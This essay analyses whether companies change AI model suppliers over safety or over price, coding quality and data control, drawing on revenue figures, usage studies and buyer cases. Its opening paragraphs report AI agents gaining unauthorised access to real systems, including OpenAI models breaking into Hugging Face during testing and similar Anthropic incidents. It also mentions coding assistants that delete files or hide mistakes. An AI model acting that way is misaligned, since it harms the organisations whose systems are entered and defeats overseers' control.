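In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their abilities. OpenAI had reduced some of the models' restrictions on hacking for the test. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said the incident highlighted the risks of using AI without proper security (Alspach, *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are ‘No Longer Theoretical’*, 2026). Accenture sells security services, so it benefits from such warnings. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

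There are no known public reports of a corporate customer leaving OpenAI, pausing its use or renegotiating its contract because of the break-in. Some may have reacted privately, since a customer that pays by use can send fewer requests without announcing it. But if many had moved away from OpenAI, its closest rival, Anthropic, would probably have been among the main beneficiaries. Anthropic's revenue growth instead slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in those months.

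Customers had commercial reasons to stay. The break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and the victim was another company. Switching to Anthropic would not have given them a supplier with a clean record, because on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Buyers also have to be careful not to punish disclosure, because developers would have a reason to report fewer incidents if customers left whichever developer reported one.

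Accuracy concerns buyers more directly than a break-in at another company. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found large differences in how often the leading models guess rather than decline to answer. Nobody seems to have published sales data showing whether customers moved to the models that guess less. Many customers might have had no reason to switch. A company that uses a model to write software can test the software, so it may tolerate guessing that would be unacceptable in a tool for checking medical facts.

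### Why companies move work to another model

Some of the best public data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software send each request to any of many models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used its daily records from January to April 2025. Users of the same app commonly relied on a mix of models. Yet demand for individual models persisted even though switching appeared easy, and the paper does not explain why. The records over-represent programming and role-playing apps and omit companies that buy directly from a developer.

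*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens conducted with OpenRouter, found that usage responds only weakly to price overall. Companies with important tasks pay for expensive models, while hobbyists look for cheap ones. According to the study, users will pay more for a model that is much better or "has a trust advantage". It does not separate the two, so users could be paying extra for better code, confidence in the developer, or both.

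Neither study gives the share of companies that change their main supplier in a year. Individual cases at least offer some reasons.

| Buyer | What it did | Reported or likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spellbook, which makes legal software | Moved much of its model spending to OpenAI | Anthropic had launched a competing legal product |
| Cursor, a coding tool | Built its own model on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 | More control over cost and behaviour |
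| An Anthropic partner with Food and Drug Administration work | Switched to a rival model | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic |
| Regulated companies | Held back from Fable 5 | Anthropic stored prompts for 30 days |

In the last two cases, Anthropic lost business, or risked losing it, over one of its own safeguards. None of the four buyers is known to have asked a developer for more safety testing. Four cases are too few to show how common each reason is, and a company that left over safety might keep quiet to stay on good terms with a supplier it may need again.

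Cost is another common complaint. One consultant said that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Developers have responded to this pressure. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Buyers can press for lower prices without organising or explaining what they want, because every customer wants a lower price and a rival can easily advertise one.

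### Whether Anthropic's growth shows a demand for safety

Anthropic presents safety as central to its purpose, and its revenue rose from less than $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In April it passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to spending data from the financial software company Ramp that Axios cites. Coding is a better explanation for this growth than companies paying for safety.

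An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, as the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts its share of the corporate coding market at 54%. Similarly, Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of the consumers Zou studied but handled 33% of coding tasks. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher. If trust decided which assistant people used, Claude's overall share should have been much larger.

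The slowdown in the third quarter also fits the coding explanation. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to the relative quality of the models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions the storage of prompts, a safety measure that may have reduced Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently want new capabilities soon after release, although a company that chose Anthropic for its reputation might upgrade just as quickly.

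Safety may still have helped sales. A coding assistant that deletes files or hides its mistakes is a worse product, so a buyer who wants good code also pays for some of the work that makes a model behave as intended. A bank choosing between two equally capable models might prefer the developer with the better reputation. Such preferences would be hard to see in total revenue, and they would not necessarily reward developers for testing for biological weapons risks or protecting model weights better.

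Enforcing safety rules can also reduce revenue directly, because a developer that looks harder for misuse should expect to lose some paying customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Many of these violations may not have involved dangerous uses.

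Developers already hold records that could show whether customers change supplier over safety or over model quality. The most informative comparison would track customers' spending before and after an event that changed a developer's safety record but not the quality of its models. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's report of its own incidents were both such events. Suppose 1,000 companies each sent half of their requests to OpenAI and half to Anthropic. If OpenAI's share fell to 45% after the break-in and recovered once Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, coding quality would be an unlikely explanation. If the share stayed at 50%, the companies either did not care about safety or saw no difference in it between the two developers. OpenRouter and Ramp could each run part of this comparison with data they collect.

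Sales figures broken down by type of work would also help. If coding quality explains Anthropic's growth, the company should have grown much less in areas where its models had no technical lead. The published split between usage charges and subscriptions can't be used to test this. A researcher could also run Zou's experiment with purchasing officers, varying the price, the model's coding score, prompt storage and whether the model has had an outside audit for dangerous capabilities. Dividing the effect of the audit by the effect of price would finally give a figure for how much companies say they would pay for the audit.

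### What using several suppliers makes possible

A company that uses two suppliers has already done most of the work of switching. Its security team has approved both, its lawyers have negotiated both contracts, and its engineers know how each model performs on the company's own tasks. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on models. If it uses one supplier, switching might cost $2 million and take four months. If a second supplier's model already handles 30% of the work, moving the rest might cost $300,000 and take two weeks. The company can then credibly threaten to leave over a practice worth $500,000 to it, which it could not do with only one supplier. It can also move a tenth of its requests as a warning and keep the account open.

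Switching saves less where a model runs inside other tools. PitchBook describes how companies have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software. A company that replaced the model would have to rebuild or recheck all of these. The cheap switching in the OpenRouter data is therefore more typical of single requests than of coding agents.

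Dividing the work among suppliers also reduces what each one stands to lose. In the example, the main supplier earns $7 million a year rather than $10 million, which lowers R in the p × m × R test even though p is higher. Companies that let software choose a model for each request may never negotiate with the developer. OpenRouter's tools, for example, can direct requests according to price and speed. A buyer could add a rule that excludes any model without a published outside safety test, but only if developers released comparable results that the software could use.

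Buyers have mostly used their ability to change supplier to get lower prices, better performance and control over their data. There is no public sign that a group of companies has threatened to move work to a rival unless a developer tested more for dangerous capabilities, secured its weights better or admitted outside auditors. The members of the banks' association who negotiated with Anthropic over stored prompts were well placed to make such a threat, but by their own account they worked out who holds the data, who holds the keys, what the automated review can access, and when a person may look.
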